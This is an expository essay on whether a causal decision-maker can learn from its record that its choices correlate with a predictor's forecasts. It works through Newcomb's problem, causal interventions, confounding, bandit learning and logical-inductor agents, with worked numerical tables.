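# Can a causal decision-maker learn that its own choices correlate with what others do?

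## The question and the two expectations behind it

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice that evaluates an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, evaluates an act by the outcomes one should expect given that the agent does it. In everyday decisions the difference hardly matters. For example, studying makes a student more likely to pass, and it is also good evidence that she will pass. The theories diverge when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

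Suppose a causal agent deals repeatedly with another agent whose moves match its own choices far more often than they would by chance. The other agent may be good at predicting the causal agent, or the two may think alike. Either way, the correlation appears in the causal agent's record of what it chose, what the other agent did and what it received in each past case. Can the causal agent learn this correlation? If it can, what may it do with that knowledge when it next has to choose, given that it must treat the other agent's move as unaffected by its choice?

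### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

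| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are undisputed but support opposite conclusions. Nozick set out both arguments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column in which Gardner had him answer readers' letters. The argument for one-boxing is that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent that one-boxes can expect $1 million and an agent that two-boxes can expect $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. Of the first 148 letter writers, 89 chose the opaque box and 37 chose both. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2009 survey cited in *Sequential Extensions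 of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018), with 31.4% favouring two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

Nozick corrected the correspondents who took two-boxing for an attempt to outwit the predictor. The two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty and to leave with $1,000, but still thinks it best to take both boxes. So the causal agent of the philosophical literature believes that its choice correlates with the prediction, but does not act on that correlation.

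### One record, two calculations

Suppose the agent has played 200 rounds. It one-boxed in 100 of them and two-boxed in the other 100, with these results:

| | Box full | Box empty | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxings | 90 | 10 | $900,000 |
| 100 two-boxings | 10 | 90 | $101,000 |

Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world that the act does not influence (here, the box is full or the box is empty), and U(a, s) for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The evidential expectation and the causal expectation of an act are then

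E(U | a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

E(U | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where each sum runs over the states. The formulas differ in one place, which Everitt and colleagues single out: an evidential agent weights each state by its probability given the act, P(s | a), and a causal agent weights it by its plain probability, P(s).

Let utility equal money. The evidential agent reads its probabilities off the rows of the table:

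- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The causal agent needs the chance of a full box whatever it chooses. The box was full in 100 of the 200 rounds, so it takes 0.5:

- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The evidential agent therefore takes one box and the causal agent takes two. Two-boxing has the higher causal expectation by exactly $1,000, whatever the chance of a full box, because that chance adds the same amount to both expectations. The evidential ranking depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *r* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher evidential expectation when *r* exceeds 0.5005.

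The same table supports both arguments. One-boxing goes with far more money when the rows are compared, but within each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. In the 100 rounds with a full box, the 90 one-boxings brought $1,000,000 each and the 10 two-boxings brought $1,001,000 each. In the rounds with an empty box, one-boxing brought nothing and two-boxing brought $1,000. The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's readers, objected on similar grounds that one-boxers had compared the average payoff of people who choose one box with that of people who choose two, when they should have compared what each choice would pay a given individual. Nozick did not think that this settled the matter, because the dispute is over which probabilities a given individual should use.

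*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a version of the problem that needs no superhuman predictor, only two prisoners who reason alike. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets eight years. A prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does has an evidential expectation of four years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent. But confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does, so a causal agent confesses.

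### Seeing and setting: the barometer

The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causal graphs. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, a case the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. The graph has one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the storm, but none between the reading and the storm. The two go together because pressure causes both, so anyone who sees the needle drop has good reason to expect bad weather.

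Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down. This doesn't make a storm more likely. The push is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable on the graph, while everything else stays the same.

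The algebra is short. In a causal graph the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For the barometer that is

P(pressure) · P(reading | pressure) · P(storm | pressure)

To intervene on the reading, we delete the middle factor and substitute the chosen value wherever the reading appears in the other two. It appears in neither, so we are left with the probability of pressure times the probability of a storm at that pressure, and P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). The conditional probability P(storm | low reading) is higher, because a low reading that arises in the usual way is evidence of low pressure.

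Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour applied this apparatus to decision theory in 1994 and concluded that causal decision theory is best understood in terms of interventions. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening* (2016) extends their analysis to stranger cases, including some with crystal balls and time travellers. Other versions of causal decision theory use counterfactual conditionals or work directly with the factors outside the agent's influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the different versions give the same advice in cases that meet their background assumptions.

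The 200 rounds fit the same pattern. Suppose the agent entered half of them disposed to one-box and the other half disposed to two-box, the predictor read this disposition without error, and the agent acted against its disposition one time in ten. These assumptions yield exactly the numbers in the record. The disposition corresponds to the air pressure, the choice to the barometer reading, and the contents of the box to the weather. When the causal agent evaluates an act, it deletes the arrow from disposition to choice, a step this report calls the cut. After the cut, the chance of a full box is the chance that the agent entered the round disposed to one-box, which is 0.5.

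The comparison is imperfect, because a finger on the needle breaks its connection with the air pressure, while a choice may not break any connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the pressure and then freely sets the dial to match it. The dial still does not cause storms, but it remains correlated with them, however freely he acts. To remove the correlation, he would have to set the dial independently of the pressure, for instance with a randomising device. An agent in Newcomb's problem is in the same position as this experimenter if its choice still results from its disposition. The agent's calculation leaves out the causal link from disposition to choice, but that link still exists in the world.

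### What the agent expects once it always two-boxes

Since two-boxing has the higher causal expectation whatever the chance of a full box, the causal agent will two-box in every round from now on. Its estimate of that chance should then fall. If it pools all its rounds, the estimate falls gradually. After another 800 two-boxings with 80 full boxes, the box has been full in 180 of 1,000 rounds, and the share keeps drifting towards one in ten. An agent that knows it will two-box can adopt the one-in-ten estimate at once. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses a different set of boxes to make the general point that an agent who notices itself leaning towards an option should become more confident that the predictor foresaw that option. With the numbers here, an agent that gives itself probability *q* of one-boxing should put the chance of a full box at 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

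| Probability of one-boxing | Chance of a full box | Causal expectation, one-boxing | Causal expectation, two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The bottom row describes the agent that has settled on two boxes. It expects $101,000 from two-boxing, which is the average that two-boxing has paid it and will keep paying. The choice is also ratifiable, meaning that two-boxing still looks best to the agent after it takes its own decision into account. But its figure for one-boxing is $100,000, although the hundred one-boxings in its record paid $900,000 on average. As a forecast of what happens when it one-boxes, that figure is $800,000 too low.

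A causal decision theorist need not read it that way. The $900,000 is an average over rounds in which the predictor had usually already filled the box. The agent now faces rounds in which nine boxes out of ten are empty, so one-boxing in those rounds would average $100,000 if it left the contents of the boxes unchanged. The agent might still one-box again as part of exploration, which means occasionally taking an act that does not look best in order to learn its results. If the predictor foresees this, one-boxing again averages $900,000, but if it does not, the box is full one time in ten and the causal figure of $100,000 is right.

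The agent knows from its record that choices and box contents are correlated, and it uses this knowledge to lower the probability it assigns to a full box from 0.5 to 0.1. The puzzle is that it then compares its two options as though the contents would be the same under either. The blog post *ACDT* describes a causal agent as cutting the incoming links to its decision but keeping track of any information it gained through them. This report uses "partial forgetting" to mean knowing the correlation but leaving it out when comparing options.

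Barometer owners do something similar when they use the needle to forecast storms but don't try to improve the weather by pushing it up, and nobody thinks they are confused. If the Newcomb agent is like them, its partial forgetting is only the difference between seeing a value and setting it. The experimenter who looked up the pressure gives a reason to doubt this. If the agent's choices are never independent of its disposition, it compares its options by imagining a kind of choice that it never makes. This may be a design flaw, perhaps one that a bookmaker could exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss.

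### Two senses of "inert"

In a model, another agent is causally inert if the decision-maker's present choice does not affect that agent's behaviour. The term covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

If a predictor filled the box last night, nothing the agent does this morning can change the contents, barring backward causation. An agent that treats the contents as fixed when it deliberates therefore believes correctly that it cannot influence them, whether or not it uses that belief well.

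An agent's choice today can influence a rival who will observe it and respond tomorrow. A causal agent that models him as unresponsive has an ordinary false belief. Causal decision theory does not justify this mistake, because it holds fixed only what the act cannot influence. The mistake resembles that of a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article who reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he should not study.

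An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows how such an error changes expected values. You prefer party A to party B but would like to avoid Bob, who wants to be where you are. There is a 50% chance that he finds out where you are going and follows you; otherwise he picks a party at random. Party A is worth 5 to you without Bob and 1 with him. If you go there, the chance of meeting him is 0.75, so the party is worth 2 on average. If you thought Bob's choice was a coin toss unconnected with yours, you would value the party at 3. Suppose we add to the exercise the option of an evening at home worth 2.5. You would then go out when you should have stayed in, because your causal graph lacks an arrow from your choice to Bob's. A causal agent with the right graph would not make this mistake.

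The same 200 rounds could also arise without any prediction. Suppose the other player waits until the agent has announced its choice, then fills the opaque box after 90% of one-box announcements and 10% of two-box announcements. Now an arrow runs from the choice to the box, and an intervention on the choice leaves that arrow in place. The chance of a full box is therefore 0.9 under do(one-box) and 0.1 under do(two-box). The causal expectations are $900,000 and $101,000, so the causal agent one-boxes along with everybody else. One of Gardner's readers, Robert Heppe, held that Newcomb's problem is this game, "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who says so must explain why the open game seems easy and the original does not.

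Repeated play can mix the two situations. In the graph that Everitt and colleagues draw for an agent that acts many times, each act influences everything after it and nothing before it. If a predictor studies the agent's past behaviour, the agent's choice today can therefore affect what the predictor puts in tomorrow's box but not what is in today's. A causal agent that cares about tomorrow may one-box today for purely causal reasons, to earn a reputation as a one-boxer. Partial forgetting appears unmixed only if the agent cares about the present round alone, or if later predictions do not depend on what it does now. An agent that starts with a record but no graph first has to find out which of these situations it is in.

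## What a record of past choices can teach

A record of past rounds shows how often the box was full when the agent took one box and how often it was full when the agent took two. To learn from this record what one-boxing causes, the agent also needs to know why it took one box in some rounds and two in others, because its choices and the predictor's forecasts may share a cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do. Statisticians call this confounding, and they usually address it by comparing cases in which the common cause took the same value or by randomizing the choice.

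### Two thousand rounds with a hidden coin

At the start of each round, a predictor reads the agent's disposition with 90% accuracy and fills the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing. In 10% of rounds, the agent then explores by tossing a fair coin to decide between one box and two. The predictor cannot observe or predict the coin toss. In the other rounds, the agent acts on its disposition.

Over 1,000 rounds in which it is disposed to one-box, the agent takes one box 950 times (900 from disposition and 50 because of the coin) and two boxes 50 times. Since the predictor reads only the disposition, the box is full 90% of the time whether the agent takes one box or two. Over another 1,000 rounds in which it is disposed to two-box, the agent takes two boxes 950 times and one box 50 times, and the box is full 10% of the time in both cases.

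| Disposition | Act | Rounds | Box full | Share full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| One-box | Two-box | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Two-box | One-box | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Two-box | Two-box | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| Both pooled | One-box | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |
| Both pooled | Two-box | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

An agent with only the first 1,000 rounds in its record would find no correlation between its choices and the contents of the box. The forecast matched its act in 860 of those rounds, but the agent one-boxed 95% of the time and the box was full 90% of the time, and two independent events with those frequencies would match just as often. A high hit rate therefore doesn't prove a correlation. One would appear here only if the agent's disposition varied, because the predictor reads nothing else.

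An agent that pools all 2,000 rounds finds a strong correlation between its choice and its payoff. It averaged $860,000 when it one-boxed and $141,000 when it two-boxed. An agent that controls for its disposition compares only rounds in which the disposition was the same. When disposed to one-box, it averaged $900,000 from one-boxing and $901,000 from two-boxing. When disposed to two-box, it averaged $100,000 and $101,000. With either disposition, the choice made no difference to how often the box was full, and taking the second box added $1,000. Weighting the two dispositions by their frequency gives a chance of a full box of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under do(one-box), and the same under do(two-box).

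The coin leads to the same answer without any knowledge of dispositions. A coin toss determined the act in 200 rounds, 100 for each act, and the box was full in 50 of the 100 rounds for each. The coin serves the same purpose here as a randomising device would have served for the experimenter with the barometer.

The pooled figures are right for someone who knows only that the agent has just one-boxed, and that person should put the chance of a full box at 86%. But the agent itself may know its disposition before it acts, in which case its act is no further evidence about the box. An evidential agent calculates with probabilities that reflect everything it knows, so if it knows its disposition, it two-boxes, as the causal agent does. In this example, the two theories recommend different choices only when the agent is unsure of its disposition.

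### The effect of the disposition

The record does show an effect of the agent's disposition, rather than its act. The box was full 90% of the time when the agent was disposed to one-box, and 10% of the time otherwise. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws Newcomb's problem in a similar way. The graph has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, but none from the act, because the act comes after the prediction.

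Sjölander then considers a policy-maker who chooses which decision theory a whole population will follow. Switching from evidential to causal decision theory raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing by some amount Δ. If evidential agents one-box and causal agents two-box, the causal population does better when Δ is smaller than *x*/*z*, where *x* is the small prize and *z* the large one. With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If we treat disposition as a proxy for decision theory, the estimate of Δ from the 2,000 rounds is 0.8, so the policy-maker should prefer a population of one-boxers.

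That estimate assumes that nothing else causes both the disposition and the forecast. But a predictor might base its forecasts on age and education, which might also shape people's dispositions. Changing someone's disposition would then leave the forecast unchanged, and Δ would be zero however strong the correlation. Even a Δ of 0.8 is only a reason to acquire a different disposition before the round starts. It doesn't help an agent in the middle of a round, because the predictor has already read its disposition.

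A predictor can also base its forecast on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent takes each act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) simulates a predictor of accuracy α that forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α) when the agent one-boxes with probability *p*. At an accuracy of 0.9 this is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, the same formula as for the agent in the previous section that was unsure what it would do. If the agent keeps *p* fixed and draws its act at random, the act is independent of the forecast, and the record shows no correlation however long it gets. The agent would have to vary *p* to learn that the box is filled more often for agents that one-box more often. The simulated agent's model allowed rewards to depend on its policy. It one-boxed when α was above about 0.55 and two-boxed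 below that, which was optimal for the prizes in that game.

### Agents that don't know why they choose

An agent can control for its disposition only if it knows what the disposition is. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because it is "transparent to itself", meaning that it is aware of the causes of its own acts. Once the agent conditions on all the direct causes of an act, observing the act and intervening to set it give the same probabilities, so the agent can estimate causal effects directly from its record.

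Their example is a hockey or football player who has to decide whether to shoot. An injury affects both her decision and her chance of scoring. The player knows whether she is injured, so she can compare shooting with not shooting when her condition is the same. A coach who doesn't know will mix up the effect of shooting with the effect of being healthy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has logged its own dispositions is like the player, and a newcomer who inherits somebody else's list of choices and box contents is like the coach.

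Sjölander points out that if everyone chose by evidential or causal decision theory, a hidden factor such as a gene could influence their choices only through the theory they follow or what they believe. So a correlation in an inherited record of people who acted on impulse may not hold for an agent that calculates.

Whether agents really are transparent to themselves is debatable. People often have an inclination without knowing where it came from. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, study what such an agent can still learn. Their agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, a set-up that computer scientists call a bandit problem. Which machine attracts a gambler depends on whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though he doesn't know this. The casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that detect both factors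 and lower the payout on the machine that attracts him. Averaged over the hidden factors, his chances of winning are:

| Machine he is inclined to play | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. State inspectors, who send players to machines at random, measure a 30% win rate on each machine, which is the legal minimum. Neither figure gives any reason to prefer one machine to the other, and standard learning algorithms do no better than choosing a machine at random. But a gambler who always plays the machine he is *not* inclined to play wins 45% of the time. He can learn to do this without knowing anything about drink or lights, because he only has to notice which machine he was about to choose and compare his options given that inclination.

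The simulations ran for 1,000 plays and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured regret, which is how much a player loses compared with one who sees the hidden factors and always picks the better machine. A standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, had an average regret of 150.47, about what one would expect from winning 30% of plays when 45% was possible. Most of the improvement came from treating the inclination as one more observed variable, which brought the regret down to 11.03. A third version also started out knowing how often gamblers win when they follow their inclinations, and its regret was 0.94.

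In a second game, machine 1 looked better on the casino floor (40% against 15%), but machine 2 looked better in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). The best policy was again to always go against one's inclination. The regrets were 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that, for this type of problem, the best policy that uses the inclination never does worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two do equally well if no hidden factor influences both inclination and payoff. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a similar result for a wider class of problems, with the caveat that a larger set of options takes more exploration.

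The data is awkward to collect, because the agent has to stop just before acting, note what it was about to do, and then choose its action at random. An agent that reconsiders may form several intentions in a row, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the last. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* uses doctors' prescribing habits as one of its examples, but *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical.

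The same method applied to the 2,000 rounds recommends two-boxing, because two boxes pay $1,000 more whichever inclination the agent notices. The agent's inclination strongly predicts how much it will get but not which act pays more, whereas in the casino the ranking of the machines reverses with the agent's inclination. The casino result therefore does not support one-boxing, although it does show that an agent can lose a lot by ignoring what it knows about its own inclinations.

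The gambler's trick also depends on what the sensors detect. They respond to drink and lights, and he beats them by making a choice that neither determines. If the casino could foresee that he would override his inclination, it could lower the payout on the machine he would actually play.

### A predictor that foresees the coin

Suppose the predictor in the 2,000 rounds forecasts the final act with 90% accuracy, even when the coin decides it. In the 1,000 rounds in which the agent is disposed to one-box, the box is now full in 855 of the 950 one-boxings but in only 5 of the 50 two-boxings, so controlling for disposition no longer makes the dependence disappear. The dependence also remains in the 200 rounds that the coin decides, where the box is full in 90 of the 100 one-boxings and 10 of the 100 two-boxings. In a medical trial, a difference like that between randomly assigned groups would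 count as excellent evidence of an effect.

Yet the predictor filled the box before the agent tossed the coin. Unless causation runs backwards, the outcome of the toss must have had causes that the predictor could read. The coin might be a computer's random-number generator, which turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that only looks random. A predictor that knows the seed can run the generator itself. The seed is then a common cause of the act and the contents of the box, so the experiment was never properly randomised.

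In principle, the agent could also control for the seed. But once seed and disposition are both fixed, the agent always does the same thing, so it can't compare one-boxing with two-boxing. The record fits a graph in which the act causes the box's contents just as well as one in which the seed causes both. It would also look the same if the other player had waited for the agent's announcement, as in the open game of the previous section. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs information that isn't in its table of acts and contents, such as when the box was closed.

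An agent that follows causal decision theory but takes its causal beliefs from randomised trials will therefore one-box against this predictor, because it will conclude that its act fills the box. An agent that also knows the order of events will reject that conclusion and two-box. Both agents apply the same decision rule to the same 2,000 rounds, but they disagree about whether randomising the choices with a coin shows what those choices cause.

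### Acts missing from the record

An agent that has always two-boxed has no data on one-boxing. After 1,000 rounds with a 90% accurate predictor, its record contains 1,000 two-boxings and about 100 full boxes, so it cannot calculate how often the box is full when it one-boxes. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it, such an agent "receives no evidence about what would have happened on counterfactual actions". Its experience cannot show whether one-boxing would bring $100,000 or $900,000 on average, because that depends on whether the predictor would foresee the change.

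A habit can also distort what the agent does observe. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes learners that keep following the same paths and pick up correlations that exist only because of those paths. Their habits then fail when something forces them off the paths.

The gap can do harm even without a predictor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that may take $5 or $10 and receives what it takes. The agent gets its beliefs from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on those statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor, roughly, as a computable process whose prices no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit. According to *Logical Induction*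 (2016), such prices can reasonably be interpreted as probabilities. The method suits decision problems because a program's output is a mathematical fact that the program may be unable to work out before it acts.

The agent can keep taking the $5 instead of the $10 forever, even if the market follows every rule of logical induction. Suppose a single trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that if the agent takes the $10, things will go badly. The agent relies on the market's prediction and takes the $5. Since the condition is never met, the bet is void, the trader loses nothing, and it can make the same bet next time.

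Exploration fixes this. If the agent occasionally tries every act, the trader loses money whenever the agent takes the $10 and nothing bad happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that exploring keeps the agent uncertain of its own choice and bases its expectations on experience. But the agent must then sometimes do things that look bad, and in a long series of decisions one of them could be disastrous.

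### LICDT and LIEDT

Researchers have tried to build both evidential and causal decision theory out of logical inductors. The resulting agents, LIEDT (evidential) and LICDT (causal), both explore occasionally, using a pseudorandom rule that their own inductor cannot predict. Otherwise, LIEDT takes the act with the highest expected utility given that it takes that act. LICDT takes the act with the highest expected utility given that it takes that act *while exploring*, which is meant to exclude correlations that mislead an agent about its influence.

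Now suppose LIEDT faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the same inductor as LIEDT. The probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the inductor's probability that LIEDT will one-box. If LIEDT starts by one-boxing, except in the 10% of rounds when it explores with even odds, it one-boxes 95% of the time and the box is full 95% of the time. The predictor can't foresee exploration any better than LIEDT can, so the box is just as likely to be full when exploration leads to two-boxing. One-boxing averages $950,000 and two-boxing averages $951,000, so LIEDT learns to two-box.

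The inductor soon learns this as well, and the chance of a full box falls to 5%. One-boxing now averages $50,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Because two-boxing still averages more, the agent keeps taking both boxes and earns about $900,000 less per round than when it started.

This is odd behaviour for an evidential agent, but the explanation is the same as in the 2,000 rounds. LIEDT can see the probability that the predictor relies on, and once it knows that number, its act gives it no further information about the box. In effect, it controls for its disposition. A cruder learner that averaged over its whole history would combine the early rounds, when it one-boxed and the box was full, with the later ones, and would find a strong dependence between its act and the box's contents. *Two Major Obstacles* describes the same outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. A logical-inductor agent starts out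 cooperating with an equally powerful imitator, finds that its exploratory defections earn it a better outcome because the imitator did not predict them, and learns to defect.

LICDT reaches the same result in this version of Newcomb's problem, because the exploratory rounds have the same averages. Against a predictor that foresees the exact act, including exploration, both agents one-box. The box is then full whenever the agent explores by one-boxing, and LICDT treats that as the result of an experiment. The same reasoning leads it to pay in XOR blackmail, a case often cited in favour of causal decision theory. So these agents' behaviour depends much more on whether the predictor can foresee their exploration than on which decision theory they were meant to follow. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies more generally how reward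 learners behave in such problems, including what behaviour they can settle into.

### Exploring predictably

Exploration gives LIEDT accurate information about what happens when it one-boxes unexpectedly, but in Newcomb's problem the large prize goes to agents that one-box when the predictor expects them to. *Predictable Exploration*, a blog post on logical-inductor agents, therefore proposes that the agent explore in a way others can foresee. If the predictor knows that the agent is exploring and will take one box, it fills the box, and the agent learns the payoff from reliable one-boxing.

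The post raises two difficulties with its own proposal. First, if the agent's inductor can foresee the exploration too, the agent knows what it is about to do, and its expectations about the other acts may again be worthless, which is the problem exploration was supposed to solve. The second difficulty arises in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that foreseeably stays silent encourages its partner to confess, so predictable exploration would teach the agent that silence leads to a bad outcome.

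For games, the post suggests exploring whole policies rather than single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will stay silent, then stays silent with a slightly higher probability. A player who can see this has a reason to stay silent, because her silence makes NicerBot's more likely. The agent would then learn that NicerBot does well and would use it outside exploration too. But this depends on the other player. LIEDT and LICDT would themselves defect against NicerBot, and a cleverer player might defect on purpose, holding out until the agent tried something more generous.

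The post has the agent decide from an earlier state of its market, when the inductor has done less computing, so that others can foresee its exploration but the agent can't. A predictor that has computed for longer can work out what the early market will do. Because deciding early also means deciding with worse beliefs, the early market chooses a policy for responding to later beliefs, which the later market supplies.

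There are far too many possible policies for the early market to evaluate, so someone has to select a manageable few. The agent must also settle how early to decide. If it waits too long, the predictor may no longer be able to foresee its exploration, but if it decides too soon, it chooses a policy using a market that has hardly learned anything. The post proposes that the agent decide at the earliest stage at which it can do so sensibly, but notes that it has no definition of "sensibly".

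## Philosophical arguments that the agent is consistent

Suppose the agent has learned from its record that the box is full in 90% of the rounds in which it takes one box and in 10% of those in which it takes two. It also knows that the predictor closed the box before it chose, so when it compares its options, it uses the same probability of a full box for both. Many causal decision theorists see nothing wrong with this. They treat cutting the link between the choice and the box's contents as a step in comparing options, and afterwards the agent still believes everything it believed before.

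### What the agent believes after the cut

The agent calculates E(U | do(a)) from its probabilities, and the calculation doesn't change them. Its probability that the opaque box is full remains 0.9 conditional on taking one box and 0.1 conditional on taking both. It will report these probabilities if asked, and bet accordingly. After taking both boxes, but before looking inside the opaque one, it will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that box is empty. It would also rather lend money to a contestant who took one box than to one who took both, when neither has opened their boxes yet.

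In each of these cases, someone's choice is evidence about how things already stand, and the agent treats it as evidence. Although one-boxing indicates that the million is probably there, the agent doesn't count the money as a result of one-boxing. It can still state the correlation, bet on it and plan around it, so it hasn't forgotten the correlation in that sense.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, distinguishes learning that an act took place from supposing that one does it. For example, a woman who doesn't know how rich she is might learn that she owns a Rolex rather than a Timex. This is good evidence that she is rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But if she supposes that she buys a Rolex, she should think of herself as poorer than if she bought a Timex, because the Rolex costs more. She can hold both views without contradicting herself.

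Learning that it did *a* and supposing that it does *a* both give an agent new probabilities in which the act is certain. When the agent learns that it did *a*, its probability for each state becomes P(s | a). When it supposes doing *a*, it shifts probability only as far as *a* would causally affect the state, an operation philosophers call imaging. If it is certain that its acts have no influence on the state, supposing *a* leaves P(s) unchanged. The agent therefore doesn't contradict itself by using P(s | a) when it learns and P(s) when it supposes. This doesn't show that an agent should compare its options by supposing them, which evidential decision theorists dispute.

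### Death in Damascus

The agent also uses the correlation while it is still deliberating. A 1978 example by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper shows this better than Newcomb's problem does. A man must be in Damascus or Aleppo at midnight. Weeks earlier, Death forecast which city he would choose and wrote that city in an appointment book. The man survives only if he is in the other one. The forecast is right 90% of the time whichever city he picks, and surviving is worth 10 and dying 0.

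If the man gives probability *x* to staying in Damascus, he should believe that Death is there with probability 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*. The causal expectation is then 9 − 8*x* for staying and 1 + 8*x* for going to Aleppo.

| Probability of staying | Chance that Death is in Damascus | Causal expectation, staying | Causal expectation, Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.625 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
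| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |

Say he starts at *x* = 0.625. Aleppo looks better by 6 to 4, so he leans towards it. But the more he expects to go to Aleppo, the more he expects to find Death there. By the time *x* has fallen to 0.25, staying looks better by 7 to 3 and he leans back. The two cities look equally good only at 0.5.

Brian Skyrms turned this wavering into a procedure. The agent averages the causal expectations of its acts, weighting each by how likely it thinks it is to choose that act. At the man's starting point, this average is 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 6 = 4.75. The agent then slightly raises the probability of any act above the average and lowers that of any act below it, revises its beliefs about the other party to match, and repeats. If the steps are small, the man settles at 0.5. A man who had forgotten the correlation would keep his first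 estimate of 0.6 and set off for Aleppo with an expectation of 6.

The agent updates in the same way in Newcomb's problem, but there the updating never changes which option it should prefer. In Death in Damascus, the expected value of going to Aleppo exceeds that of staying by 16*x* − 8, which changes sign at *x* = 0.5 because the better city depends on where Death is. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. An agent that starts out nearly certain it will one-box and follows Skyrms's procedure therefore moves all the way to two-boxing, while its expected payoff falls from about $900,000 to $101,000.

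At the balance point in Damascus, the man's causal calculation values each city at 5 out of 10. Yet he knows that Death's forecasts are right 90% of the time, so he knows that he has one chance in ten of surviving wherever he goes. The value of 5 is a sound forecast only if his final choice is independent of what Death wrote. Tossing a coin that Death can't foresee would make the choice independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the toss as a ratifiable choice on that assumption. If Death foresees the coin too, the man still has one chance in ten, though his causal calculation values each city at 5. He isn't inconsistent, because he can work out both numbers and explain what each one measures, but his comparison of the cities leaves out Death's accuracy, the fact that matters most to his prospects.

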